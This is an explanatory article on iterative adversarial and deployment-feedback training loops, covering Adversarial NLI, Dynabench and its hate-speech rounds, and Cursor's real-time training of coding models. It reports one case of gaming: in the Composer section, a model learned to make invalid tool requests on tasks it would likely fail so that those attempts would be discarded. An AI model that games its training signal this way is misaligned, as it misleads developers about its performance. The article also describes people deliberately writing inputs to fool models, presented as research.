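# Training models in repeated rounds of human interaction: Dynabench, deployed chatbots and their results

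## How a loop of human interaction and retraining works

Training in repeated rounds of human interaction is a way to improve a machine-learning model after its initial training. In each round, people talk to the model or try to make it fail, and its developers turn the results into new training data and retrain it. People then interact with the new version in the next round. In conventional training, by contrast, developers assemble a dataset, train on it once and publish a score.

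Much of the early research came from Facebook AI Research and dealt with small language models. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) presented Dynabench, a public web platform for running such rounds, and companies have since applied the loop to chatbots and coding assistants that people already use. The hope is that the rounds can go on indefinitely, each producing a better model than the last. Whether the models do keep improving depends a good deal on what one measures.

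The loop draws on earlier work. Ettinger, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems*, adapted a "build it, break it" contest from computer security, in which some teams submitted language systems and others wrote sentences to make them fail. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Dungeon*, ran "Mechanical Turker Descent", five rounds in which 30 paid workers competed to train the best agent for a text adventure game and then pooled their data. The resulting agent carried out 41.8% of test commands correctly, against 33.4% for an agent trained on data collected the ordinary way for the same total pay. The goal of running the loop indefinitely comes from research on never-ending learning, which produced NELL, a program that began reading the web around the clock in January 2010.

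### Training, testing and annotation artifacts

Natural language inference (NLI) is a convenient running example. The model reads a short passage and a second sentence, the hypothesis, and picks one of three labels: the passage entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral).

A model learns a task from examples with the correct labels. Developers usually start with a language model already trained on a huge body of general text and train it further on a much smaller set of task examples, a step called fine-tuning. In a loop, retraining usually means fine-tuning again with more examples.

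Developers divide their examples into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the model's internal numbers, and the validation set, or development set, to choose between versions of the model and decide when to stop training. They keep the test set out of training and these choices, so that the model's score on it estimates how well the model will do on new examples. The usual score is accuracy, the share of test examples that the model labels correctly. With three equally common labels, random guessing gets about 33%.

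A high test score can still mislead, because the training and test examples often come from the same writers with the same habits. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) examined SNLI and MultiNLI, the two standard NLI datasets of the time. For both, crowd workers read a sentence and wrote one hypothesis for each label. A simple classifier that saw only the hypothesis, without the original sentence, got 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MultiNLI right, while always guessing the most common label gets about 35%.

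This happens because hurried writers reuse the same tricks. To write a contradiction, they add "nobody" or "never". For a neutral sentence they add a purpose ("to catch a stick"), and for an entailment they replace "dog" with "animal". An accidental pattern that reveals the label is called an annotation artifact. These artifacts inflated the scores of the leading models. The best model that Gururangan and colleagues retrained got 93.4% on the SNLI test examples that the hypothesis-only classifier had solved, but 72.7% on the rest. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) again lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the strongest indicators of contradiction, and *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that NLI data written by language models also contains artifacts.

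Cleaning up the data afterwards also works poorly. Deleting every contradiction that contains "no" creates a new artifact, because the word then appears mostly in entailments and neutral examples. Gururangan and colleagues suggested, among other remedies, letting a model flag overused tricks while people are still writing. Adversarial data collection does something close to this by asking people for examples that a live model gets wrong but other people get right. Writers who rely on "never" soon notice that the model has learned the pattern, so they have to think of something else.

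### One round, step by step

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) ran three rounds with paid crowd workers in *Adversarial NLI*. An example from the second round shows the steps.

The round starts with a model in the loop, the live model whose answers people see as they write. In this round, it was a group of models fine-tuned on existing NLI data and the first round's examples. The software picked one of them at random for each attempt, which kept writers from exploiting the quirks of a single model.

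The next step is collection. A writer received the target label "contradiction" and a passage explaining that melee weapons are used for hand-to-hand combat, unlike ranged weapons. The writer typed "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The model wrongly answered "entailment", so the attempt succeeded. If the model had been right, the writer could have checked the probability it gave each label and tried again, up to ten times. This live feedback seems to help a little on its own. In the game experiment by Yang and colleagues, telling workers whether the current model already handled their example raised the final agent's accuracy from 38.6% to 40.2%, with the number of examples held equal.

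A writer can also "fool" a model by being wrong, so the next step is verification, in which other people label the example independently. In this case one verifier chose contradiction, another chose neutral, and a third settled the disagreement by siding with the writer. If the verifiers reach no agreement, the example is discarded.

Next the researchers sort the new data and mix it with the old. The round's validation and test sets contained only confirmed model errors. The training set contained other confirmed errors, along with unverified attempts that the model had answered correctly. The melee example went into the validation set, so it was never used for training. Some test examples came from writers whose work did not appear in the training set, to check that the model was not just learning individual writing styles. To explain why the older datasets stay in the mixture, Kiela and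 colleagues cite work on question answering in which a model trained only on adversarial examples got worse at ordinary questions, while a model trained on both kinds did not.

Finally, the researchers fine-tune a new model on the mixture, test it, and have writers interact with it in the next round. Repeating these steps with a retrained model each time is called dynamic adversarial data collection.

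### Hostile writers and ordinary users

In the melee example, the person's job was to make the model fail. Crowd workers, volunteers and trained specialists can all do this job, and they produce corrected labels. Here the model answered "entailment", and the correct label is "contradiction". Such a label is explicit and other people can check it, but it is expensive and comes from an artificial situation, since hardly anyone talks to a model in order to make it fail.

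The other kind of loop uses deployment data, meaning conversations between a released model and people who use it for their own purposes. This data is far more plentiful and comes from real use. But users rarely provide a correct answer, so developers have to derive a training signal from what users do provide.

One such signal is the human's reply. Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, built a chatbot that estimates after each turn how satisfied its partner is. If the estimate is high, the partner's next message becomes a training example of what to say in that situation. This works for small talk because both sides play the same role, but it would make less sense for a help desk. If the estimate is low, the chatbot asks "What should I have said instead?" and keeps the answer as a different kind of training example. The chatbot's own messages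 never become training targets, because a model that imitates itself repeats its own mistakes.

A rating, such as a thumbs-up or a score from 1 to 5, is more direct. Developers can use ratings to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers and guides the training of the first. Most users don't rate anything, so a lot of recent work focuses on implicit feedback, meaning signs of quality in what users say or do next.

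A follow-up message is one example. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, describe a user who asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet, gets "YES, water is wet", and complains about the extra words. Their method shows the complaint to the same model together with the original question, and recalculates how probable each piece of the original answer would have been. The training signal for each piece is

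log [ P(piece | conversation and complaint) / P(piece | conversation) ].

Training lowers the probability of pieces that the complaint makes less likely, which have a negative value, and reinforces pieces that the complaint makes more likely. No one has to write a better answer or give a score.

A model can also be trained on users' actions. Cursor, the maker of a code editor, trains its autocomplete model on whether programmers accept or ignore its suggestions. The company has reported that it takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and gather the data for the next step.

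Nobody has verified the data from these interactions, so it is filtered instead, and filtering can go badly wrong. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, used simulated users and retrained two very small models every night on the day's attempts that a "judge" had accepted as successes. In a customer-service test, where customers could not see whether the agent had done what they asked, 80% of the accepted attempts were failures for which the customer had politely said thanks. In a shopping test, across 97 two-week runs, those with a larger share of failures among the accepted attempts tended to end worse, with a rank correlation of −0.81 (−1 would be a perfect inverse ordering). Clean training data alone did not sustain performance either. A stricter filter kept four of five runs close to the best achievable level for two weeks, but it accepted few attempts, and by day 60 performance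 had sunk to that of a model judging its own work. Because the users were simulated and the models tiny, the percentages may not carry over to large assistants, but the tendency to mistake politeness for success probably does.

Filtering out examples can also create an unintended incentive. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a loop at Cursor that collects users' responses to a coding model, retrains it, checks it for regressions and releases it again as often as every five hours. The team at first discarded examples in which the model had made an invalid request to a tool, such as a malformed command to read a file. Because discarded examples carried no penalty, the model learned to make invalid requests on tasks it would probably fail. The team fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures.

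Many studies of user conversations run the procedure once, on stored data, so they do not test a loop. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on 14,000 logged conversations that users had held with other models. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) also used fixed data. It predicts "major gains" from a continually updated model but does not test one.

### Four answers to "is it still improving?"

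Suppose a team runs three rounds of adversarial collection, starting with a model that scores 70% on a fixed, independent test. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New examples | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Cost of the round | $10,000 | $15,000 | $40,000 |
| Confirmed error rate of the model in the loop | 30% | 20% | 12% |
| Retrained model's accuracy on the newest round's test | 55% | 48% | 45% |
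| Retrained model's accuracy on the fixed test | 76% | 79% | 80% |
| Gain on the fixed test per 1,000 new examples | 0.6 points | 0.3 points | 0.05 points |
| Gain on the fixed test per $10,000 | 6 points | 2 points | 0.25 points |

Different measures give different pictures of the same model's progress, and all of them are accurate. The live error rate shows the model getting harder to fool each round, but the model appears to get worse when judged on the newest round's test. A fixed test shows it improving slowly, while the gain from money spent on new data has nearly disappeared.

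The validated model error rate, measured during live interaction, is the number of human-confirmed model errors divided by the number of examples written. It comes closest to measuring what people experience, but Nie and colleagues note that it tracks model quality only if the writers stay equally good and the passages equally hard. The rate rises as writers gain practice and falls when they get bored. It also lags by a round, so the 12% in the table is for the model produced in round 2. For a released assistant, where no one confirms each error, the nearest equivalent is an A/B test, which serves the old and new versions to different users. Jackson and colleagues report one in which dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

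The test changes with each round. It consists of examples that beat the model in the loop, so if there was only one such model, that model scores exactly zero on it. A lower score in round 3 than in round 2 may therefore reflect a harder test rather than a weakness in the model. Distinguishing the two requires running the same model on the tests from every round. Kiela and colleagues recommend doing this, and adding any good static tests, because of a risk they call cyclical "progress", in which the people writing examples concentrate on the latest weakness while the model loses what it learned in earlier rounds.

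A fixed test is well suited to detecting diminishing returns, where each further round or example adds less than the one before. The decline in Kongsilp's longer runs was visible because the models were repeatedly tested on the same held-out tasks. But scores on a fixed test can stay flat despite a real improvement if the test has artifacts of its own or lacks the kind of sentence that writers have been attacking. The most demanding fixed test is an out-of-distribution test, whose examples come from a different source than the training data.

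According to Kiela and colleagues, a validated example costs about $0.50 for SNLI, $0.64 for MultiNLI and closer to $1.00 for Adversarial NLI. They expect the cost to rise in later rounds because more attempts fail against a stronger model. In response to objections about cost, they say a hard example may be worth more and stay useful for longer, though they call this a bet.

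## Adversarial NLI: three rounds of trying to fool a model

The melee-weapons example comes from Adversarial NLI, a dataset of about 163,000 training examples that Nie and colleagues first released in 2019. Meta AI (2020), then known as Facebook AI, claimed when announcing it that repeated rounds make the task "impossible to saturate". If a model picks up a bias, people can exploit it in the next round, and the new examples help to correct it. Three rounds are too few to settle that claim, but they all use the same task and each has its own test set, so we can see where each round's data helped.

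### Collecting the examples

Nie and colleagues hired writers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Each new sentence had to match a target label, worded plainly as "definitely correct", "definitely incorrect" or neither. In the first round, writers had five tries per passage instead of ten. When the model mislabeled a sentence, the writer also explained why the model might have failed.

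Two verifiers then checked each apparent error, and a third broke ties. The verifiers could overrule the writer by agreeing on a different label, and the example could then go only into the training set. Standard pay rose as the rounds got harder. Writers earned a bonus for each confirmed error, so tricking the model with a wrong label earned them nothing extra.

For round 1, Nie and colleagues used BERT, which Google had released in 2018, and fine-tuned it on SNLI and MultiNLI. For round 2, they switched to RoBERTa, a stronger Facebook model with a similar design. They added the first round's data and FEVER, a dataset of claims paired with evidence, to the training set, and trained several copies from different random starting points to form an ensemble. The round 3 ensemble was also trained on the second round's data.

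| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, Wikipedia only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model in the loop | BERT | RoBERTa | RoBERTa | RoBERTa |
| Training examples | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 | 19,920 |
| Test examples | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 200 |
| Error rate before verification | 29.68% | 16.59% | 17.47% | 14.79% |
| Validated model error rate | 18.33% | 8.07% | 8.60% | 6.92% |
| Mean tries per passage | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 7.4 |
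| Mean time per confirmed error | 199 s | 355 s | 284 s | 337 s |

The rate at which writers fooled the model fell from 18.33% in round 1 to 8.07% in round 2, but much of that drop probably came from the switch from BERT to RoBERTa. On the round 1 test, where BERT scores zero by construction, RoBERTa got 47.6% before it had trained on any adversarial data. Round 2 also added FEVER data and allowed writers more tries, so the drop does not show how much the first round's examples contributed.

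The share of apparent errors that verifiers confirmed also fell, from 62% in round 1 to just under half in rounds 2 and 3, so more of their work was wasted. As real errors became rarer, wrong or debatable labels made up more of the apparent errors.

Round 3 is harder to interpret because the texts changed too. The first two rounds used short Wikipedia passages. The third added news, fiction, court and debate transcripts, how-to instructions and passages from an older NLI dataset, to test the model on unfamiliar material. The overall error rate rose slightly, to 8.60%, although the model had been trained on 45,460 more examples. The rate fell to 6.92% on Wikipedia passages but was about 9% on the new sources. The change also affects the round 3 test, since five-sixths of its examples come from the new sources.

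*ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020) found a much wider gap between kinds of text. One of the round 3 models gave the correct label an average probability of 0.55 on Wikipedia examples and at most 0.26 on any other kind. But the Wikipedia examples appear to include those from rounds 1 and 2, which were written to fool earlier models, so the kind of text probably explains only part of the gap.

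The fairest comparison is between round 2 and the Wikipedia part of round 3. Both used RoBERTa with the same limit on tries, and the main difference is that the round 3 model was also trained on the examples collected in round 2. The validated error rate fell by about a seventh. That is a modest gain given that round 2 collected almost three times as many examples as round 1, though writers may also have become more skilled, which would hide some of the improvement.

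### Accuracy after each round

Nie and colleagues also trained RoBERTa on increasingly large mixtures of data and ran each version on all three tests. Each row below adds to the training data of the row above, and the figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI and MultiNLI | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 | 92.6 | 90.8 |
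| + FEVER | 54.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 | 92.7 | 90.6 |
| + round 1 | 68.7 | 19.3 | 22.0 | 92.8 | 90.9 |
| + round 2 | 71.2 | 44.3 | 20.4 | 92.9 | 91.0 |
| + round 3 | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 92.6 | 91.0 |

Each round's data helped most on that round's own test, but it also helped a little on the earlier ones. Adding the third round's data raised RoBERTa's score by 2.6 points on the first test and 4.6 on the second, so the model was not losing what it had learned before.

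It is harder to tell from this table whether training prepares a model for what writers will think of next. The round 2 and round 3 tests consist of examples that RoBERTa got wrong, so its scores on them are artificially low at the start. BERT is a better guide because writers stopped targeting it after round 1. On the round 3 test, it scored 28.8% without adversarial data, 29.3% with the first round's data and 33.4% with the first two rounds' data, a total gain of less than five points. Adding round 3's own data raised its score to 46.1%. On the round 1 test, BERT scored 57.3% before the third round's data was added and 57.2% after.

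Adding the adversarial data barely changed scores on the older tests. Nie and colleagues reported record scores on both, including 92.9% on SNLI against a previous best of 91.6%. But RoBERTa already scored 92.6% without any adversarial data, so most of that gain came from the model. The useful finding is that adding such different data did not hurt performance on the older tasks.

Results were more mixed on a set of "stress tests", which other researchers had built using rules to probe particular weaknesses. Adding all three rounds to the training data raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 62.1% to 80.6% on numerical reasoning and from 81.6% to 85.9% on one of two antonym tests. Nie and colleagues also list negation and word overlap among the skills that benefited, but compared with RoBERTa trained without the adversarial data, accuracy rose by only 0.3 points on one version of the negation test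 and fell by 0.5 points on word overlap. All these models were tuned on some examples of each stress test, so the scores do not measure performance on a completely unfamiliar test.

### Is an adversarial example worth more?

Adding data usually helps, whatever its source, so Nie and colleagues also compared two training sets of equal size. One contained about 943,000 examples from SNLI and MultiNLI. The other replaced roughly a sixth of those examples with adversarial data. The scores are for RoBERTa on the development sets.

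| Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data only | 48.0 | 24.8 | 31.1 | 93.2 | 90.8 |
| Same size, part adversarial | 73.3 | 42.4 | 40.5 | 93.3 | 90.8 |

A comparison with smaller training sets gave similar results, with gains of 15 to 28 points on the adversarial examples and changes of half a point or less on SNLI and MultiNLI. Nie and colleagues conclude that a model learns more from each adversarial example than from each non-adversarial one.

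The experiment supports only the narrower claim that replacing some ordinary data with adversarial data greatly improves performance on adversarial tests without reducing it on ordinary ones. The adversarial tests come from the same procedure and the same kinds of passage as the adversarial training data. A fair control would have needed people to write ordinary hypotheses about those same passages, as a later, longer experiment did. The comparison also matched the number of examples but not the cost of collecting them. Each confirmed error took between three and six minutes on average, and Nie and colleagues left a detailed comparison of cost and time to future work.

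Most of the adversarial training data consists of attempts that the model got right. In rounds 2 and 3, fewer than one in ten of the examples people wrote were confirmed model errors. When Nie and colleagues trained on equal amounts of each kind, the confirmed errors were far more useful. In the later rounds, models trained only on attempts that the model got right did no better than chance. Round 3's total of 100,459 examples therefore overstates how productive the round was.

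### The hypothesis-only check

Adversarial collection was supposed to remove annotation artifacts. To check whether it did, Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the hypotheses alone. If no artifacts remained, this model should score about 33% on the three new test sets.

| Model | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model, all data | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 92.6 | 91.0 |
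| Hypothesis only, all data | 49.7 | 46.3 | 42.8 | 71.4 | 60.2 |
| Hypothesis only, SNLI and MultiNLI | 33.1 | 29.4 | 32.2 | 71.8 | 62.0 |

Reading the passage raised the full model's score by 2.6 points in round 2 and 1.6 in round 3. With tests of 1,000 and 1,200 examples, differences that small could be due to chance. In the bottom row, the clues in SNLI and MultiNLI were useless on the new tests, which suggests that the writers had stopped leaving those clues, but the adversarial data evidently has others.

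Nie and colleagues saw two possible explanations: the tests were very hard, or the training data was bad. To rule out bad data, they trained RoBERTa on the adversarial examples alone and tested it on MultiNLI. It got about 86%, as good as BERT trained on SNLI and MultiNLI together, even though BERT had nearly six times as much data, including MultiNLI's own training examples. They concluded that the tests were too hard for the models of the time. RoBERTa is the stronger model, so the comparison somewhat overstates the quality of the adversarial data, but it still shows that the data was usable.

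Later results support the claim that the tests are difficult. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, trained a simple classifier on the words and word pairs in the hypotheses alone. It scored 42.0% to 43.1% on the three rounds and 54.3% on MultiNLI. Several language models that also read the passages now average over 70%, so the passages did contain information that RoBERTa had not used. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also deleted all nouns from the test examples. Models that answered without reasoning first kept 36% to 72% of their above-chance performance on MultiNLI but only 14% to 29% on Adversarial NLI, which suggests that far fewer of its examples can be solved from clues in the remaining words.

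RoBERTa's gains in rounds 2 and 3 are still weak evidence of better reading. It roughly doubled its scores there, but a model that was not given the passages did almost as well. Results for the test-only writers raise a similar doubt. Before adversarial training, RoBERTa did about equally well on their examples and on the full test (31.4% and 31.1%). Afterwards it scored 49.7% on theirs and 53.7% overall. Nie and colleagues call the difference negligible, but it appeared during training, most likely because the model had learned some habits of the writers whose examples it was trained on.

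### What fooled the models

A linguist spent several hundred hours tagging all 3,200 development examples by the kind of inference a person needs to reach the right label. Many examples received more than one tag. Reasoning from outside knowledge or plausibility was the most common kind in every round, rising from 58.4% of examples in round 1 to 63.9% in round 3, according to Williams and colleagues. One round 3 passage describes a motorcyclist colliding with a lamppost, and the hypothesis reads "The Lamppost was stationary." The passage doesn't say this, so the reader has to know that lampposts don't move.

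Williams and colleagues use the category "basic" for inferences such as negation, comparison, cause and effect or the meanings of related words. These rose from 31.4% of examples in the first round to 41.2% in the second and 50.2% in the third. "Tricky" examples, which involve wordplay, changes of word order or what a speaker implies without stating, stayed between 25% and 30%. In one of them, a man gives "all the information he felt comfortable sharing", and the writer changed "all" to "some". The model labelled this an entailment, but the verifiers agreed with the writer that it was a contradiction.

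Numbers and dates mattered in 40.8% of round 1 examples, 38.5% of round 2 examples and far fewer in round 3. The large drop in round 3 came with the new texts. Over the whole dataset, numbers mattered in 39.7% of Wikipedia examples, 17.2% of news examples and 3.5% of fiction examples, since encyclopedia articles tend to open with dates and stories do not. Williams and colleagues suggest that the earlier decline may have occurred because writers found a weakness, the model learned from their examples and the writers moved on. But that decline is tiny, and when a second expert re-tagged 300 examples, the two experts agreed only 72% of the time on whether a broad category applied. The stress test shows that RoBERTa did get better at numerical reasoning, but the mix of examples in each round is poor evidence of that improvement.

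A few labels have gone out of date. One passage describes *Toolbox Murders*, a 2004 remake of a 1978 film, and the hypothesis is that it "is both 41 years old and 15 years old". Entailment was the correct label in 2019, but a model using the current year could reasonably reject the hypothesis.

### Scores since 2020

The three tests are still used, now mostly on general language models that are prompted rather than fine-tuned on the adversarial data. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 did little better than chance. HyperAI's leaderboard *Natural Language Inference On Anli Test* lists Google's PaLM 2-L (2023) at 73.1%, 63.4% and 67.1% on the three rounds, with one worked example in the prompt. In *Lost in Inference* (2024), Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues tested six models on the round 3 development set, the largest being Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. None scored above 70%, and the set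 was the hardest of the five NLI benchmarks they tried.

The broadest recent set of scores comes from Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, published in November 2026. These are averages over the three rounds.

| Model | Accuracy, November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.7, with reasoning (400 examples per task) | 77.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 75.2% |
| GPT-4o | 71.4% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 63.6% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 61.6% |
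| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, without reasoning | 57.7% |
| RoBERTa from 2020, fine-tuned on all rounds | 56.1% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 55.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 51.4% |

The list has no models from Anthropic or Google, and GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the best available score is probably higher. A perfect score is not a realistic target, because the verifiers in the original study agreed with the writer's label only 84% to 86% of the time, depending on the round.

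Small models still do poorly on Adversarial NLI. In *The ROI of Small Examples*, Perez, Gabín and Parapar (2026) tested six open models on round 3 using macro-F1, which weights each label equally and is not directly comparable with accuracy. In results from November 2026, the models scored between 45.5 and 61.5 without worked examples, and the best, Gemma 3 27B, reached 66.84 with 24 examples. *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (September 2026) describes a fine-tuned model with 0.8 billion parameters that receives each text only as a graph of simple statements. After training on SNLI, it scored at or below chance on all three rounds. After further training on the adversarial data, it scored 57.6%, 48.0% and 44.9%, close to the original RoBERTa's scores on rounds 2 and 3.

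The initial training data of some current models may have included the test examples. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched public training data for the OLMo family and found text from the passages of over 70% of examples in rounds 1 and 2, but from only 1% to 4% of the longer hypotheses. So the models were probably trained on the Wikipedia articles but rarely on the test questions themselves. No such search is possible for Grok and GPT-4o, because their training data is secret.

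Most of the progress on these fixed tests since 2020 has come from larger models with more general training, without further rounds of Adversarial NLI. Meta AI's claim was about the procedure, and Nie and colleagues proposed collecting another round when the tests became too easy. A fourth round followed on Dynabench.

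## The Dynabench platform and its four first tasks

Facebook AI Research opened Dynabench to the public on September 24, 2020, to apply the kind of rounds that had produced Adversarial NLI to more tasks. Researchers were running out of hard tests. According to Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020), they took about 18 years to build a model that matched people on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and about six to surpass people on ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs. On GLUE, a collection of language tasks, it took about a year.

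Most researchers didn't believe that these models understood language as well as people do, so they suspected the tests. Annotation artifacts also appeared outside NLI. In one standard set of questions about images, for example, the answer to "how many" is frequently 2. Meta AI claimed of Dynabench, as it had of Adversarial NLI, that the process "cannot saturate", but this is true only as long as someone keeps running rounds. It also argued that the real measure of a model is how often it makes mistakes when interacting with people.

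### Writing an example

The platform runs in a web browser. In the sentiment task, a writer picks a label, such as "positive", and types a sentence that people would call positive but the model might not. Meta AI's example is a restaurant review that begins "The tacos are to die for!" and then complains that it stinks that the reviewer can't go back soon. As in Adversarial NLI, the writer sees the model's probabilities immediately and can try again.

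An "inspect model" function shows how much each word contributed to the prediction. The writer can also explain why the label is right and, separately, why the model got it wrong. After verification, the platform publishes the data without the writers' names.

Academics from outside Facebook were the "owners" of each task: the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill for NLI, University College London for question answering, Stanford for sentiment, and the Alan Turing Institute with the University of Sheffield for hate speech. Facebook promised to pay for writers on these four tasks. Volunteers could also take part, and a leaderboard ranked them by how well they fooled models. Kiela and colleagues particularly wanted expert linguists, because crowd workers in the later rounds of Adversarial NLI had fooled the model in fewer than one attempt in ten.

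### The first figures

In 2021, Kiela and colleagues reported the following totals.

| Task | Writers | Rounds | Examples | Validated model error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | Crowd workers | 4 | 170,294 | 33.24% |
| Question answering | Crowd workers | 2 | 36,406 | 33.74% |
| Sentiment | Crowd workers | 3 | 19,975 | 35.00% |
| Hate speech | Trained annotators | 4 | 41,255 | 43.90% |

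The tasks differed in too many ways to conclude that hate speech was the hardest for models. Kiela and colleagues warn that the tasks used different interfaces and different models in the loop. The definition of an error also differs. A hate speech model chooses between two labels and a sentiment model between three, while a question-answering model must select a stretch of text, and the platform counts an error if too few of its words match the writer's answer. The hate speech annotators also had months of training and feedback.

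The loop was also less far along than the table suggests. The three original rounds of Adversarial NLI, collected before the launch, contain 169,265 examples, which leaves only about 1,000 for the new fourth round. That round used passages from a wider range of Wikipedia articles and two models with different architectures. The 33.24% error rate in the table probably describes only the fourth round, since no earlier round exceeded 18.33%. In question answering, the first round came from an earlier study, *Beat the AI*. It contained three sets of 12,000 examples, according to the dataset's description on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, so the second round had contributed about 400.

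The sentiment total of 19,975 matches the size of a single round in *DynaSent* (Potts, Geiger and colleagues, 2020), which reports that writers fooled the model about 19% of the time, not 35%. *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020) gives an overall error rate of 36.6% for the same 41,255 hate speech examples. Kiela and colleagues used preliminary results, which may account for the difference. Hate speech was thus the only one of the four tasks with several large rounds collected on the platform, each against a retrained model.

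### Hate speech: four rounds with trained annotators

The hate speech model classifies texts by whether they are abusive towards a group because of a characteristic such as ethnicity, religion, gender or sexual orientation. Models of the time often relied on individual words, so they might flag a harmless sentence because it contained "gay", or miss an insult that contained no slurs.

Vidgen and colleagues hired 20 annotators for four months at £16 an hour, and two experts in online hate supervised them. The starting model was RoBERTa, fine-tuned on 468,928 entries from 11 public datasets of hateful and toxic language. After each round, the team retrained RoBERTa on the old and new data and gave the new model to the annotators. The annotators' instructions changed during the project.

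| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New instruction | Invent anything that fools the model | Use a list of known weaknesses; edit half the entries to flip the label | Take inspiration from real hateful posts | Research one target group each |
| Entries | 11,157 | 9,996 | 9,950 | 10,152 |
| Share that fooled the model | 54.7% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 27.7% |

From the second round on, half the data consisted of minimal edits, in which an annotator changed an existing entry as little as possible to turn hate into non-hate or the reverse. The annotator could replace the target, so that an attack on black people became an attack on the local council, or negate the claim, as in "Muslims are not a threat to the UK". Because the two versions share almost all their words, a model can't easily succeed by memorizing the vocabulary of hateful posts.

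Annotators made these edits without seeing the model's answers. This makes the fall in the error rate from 54.7% in round 1 to 34.3% in round 2 harder to interpret, because people adjusted every entry to the model's live responses in round 1 but only half the entries in round 2. The first model had also learned from datasets with varying definitions of hate, so some of its early errors may reflect a different definition. But the annotators became more skilled, so Vidgen and colleagues think the error rate understates the model's improvement. The error rate hardly changed between rounds 3 and 4.

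The checking was more thorough than in Adversarial NLI. In rounds 2 to 4, three to five other annotators judged each original entry that had fooled the model, one annotator judged each edit, and an expert reviewed the disputed cases. Agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, fell from 0.815 in round 2 to 0.55 and 0.52 in the last two rounds, as subtler forms of hate became more common.

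Working in rounds also let the team correct mistakes in the procedure. In round 2, some annotators had reused one sentence, changing only the group it mentioned. This raised their success rate but gave the model an easy pattern to learn, so the team banned using templates. The team also found that scores dropped substantially on entries from annotators whose work was not in the training data, so from then on about half of each test set came from such annotators.

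#### Each model on each round's test

The test sets contain a cross-section of each round's entries, including those the model got right, so a model does not score zero on its own round. Scores are macro-F1 out of 100.

| Training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test | Round 4 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets (model attacked in round 1) | 44.8 | 54.4 | 66.1 | 60.9 |
| + round 1 (attacked in round 2) | 90.2 | 66.1 | 62.9 | 60.9 |
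| + round 2 (attacked in round 3) | 91.4 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 74.8 |
| + round 3 (attacked in round 4) | 92.0 | 78.0 | 75.9 | 76.0 |

The first round's data doubled the score on its own test but did not improve the scores on the tests from rounds 3 and 4. The second round's data raised both of those scores by about 14 points, even though people wrote those tests later. The third round's data changed every score by about a point or less, which is close to the variation between training runs.

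Some rounds had extra weight in training these models. The fourth model was trained on the round 2 data repeated a hundred times and the round 3 data only once. Vidgen and colleagues also trained a series without repetition, which gives a fairer view of what each round contributed. The figures below are the changes in score when they added each round's data to all the earlier data.

| Data added | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test | Round 4 test |
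|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | +43.9 | +11.7 | +1.1 | +2.5 |
| Round 2 | +2.3 | +8.6 | +7.6 | +8.2 |
| Round 3 | +0.1 | +2.3 | −0.1 | +2.4 |
| Round 4 | −0.9 | +0.9 | +2.2 | −1.0 |

This is a fairly clear case of diminishing returns. In one respect it is worse than Adversarial NLI, where each round's data helped a lot on its own test, because here the fourth round's data did not help on the fourth test at all. Dilution may be part of the reason, since the round added only about 8,000 training entries to 469,000 old ones. But even without the older data, a model trained on the fourth round alone scored 69.6 on that round's test, below the 74.9 scored by a model trained on the second round alone.

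The second round may have been so productive because of the minimal edits, the list of weaknesses, the retrained model in the loop, or some combination. All three were introduced at the same time, and Vidgen and colleagues left a comparison of edited and original entries for later. They also had no control group writing ordinary entries for the same pay, so the experiment does not show that fooling a model was necessary.

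#### HateCheck

The team also tested its models on HateCheck, which other researchers had built from interviews with 21 workers at non-governmental organizations and a review of earlier studies. HateCheck has 3,728 short entries in 29 groups, and each group is designed to expose one weakness, such as mistaking a quotation of hate speech for hate speech. Kiela and colleagues report that accuracy rose from 60% for the first model to 94% for the last. (Vidgen and colleagues give 95% for the last model, but they also report 95% on hateful entries and 93% on the others, which works out to about 94% overall.) The best model that HateCheck's creators had tested, the toxicity classifier from Google's Perspective, scored 77% overall and 48% on the non-hateful entries.

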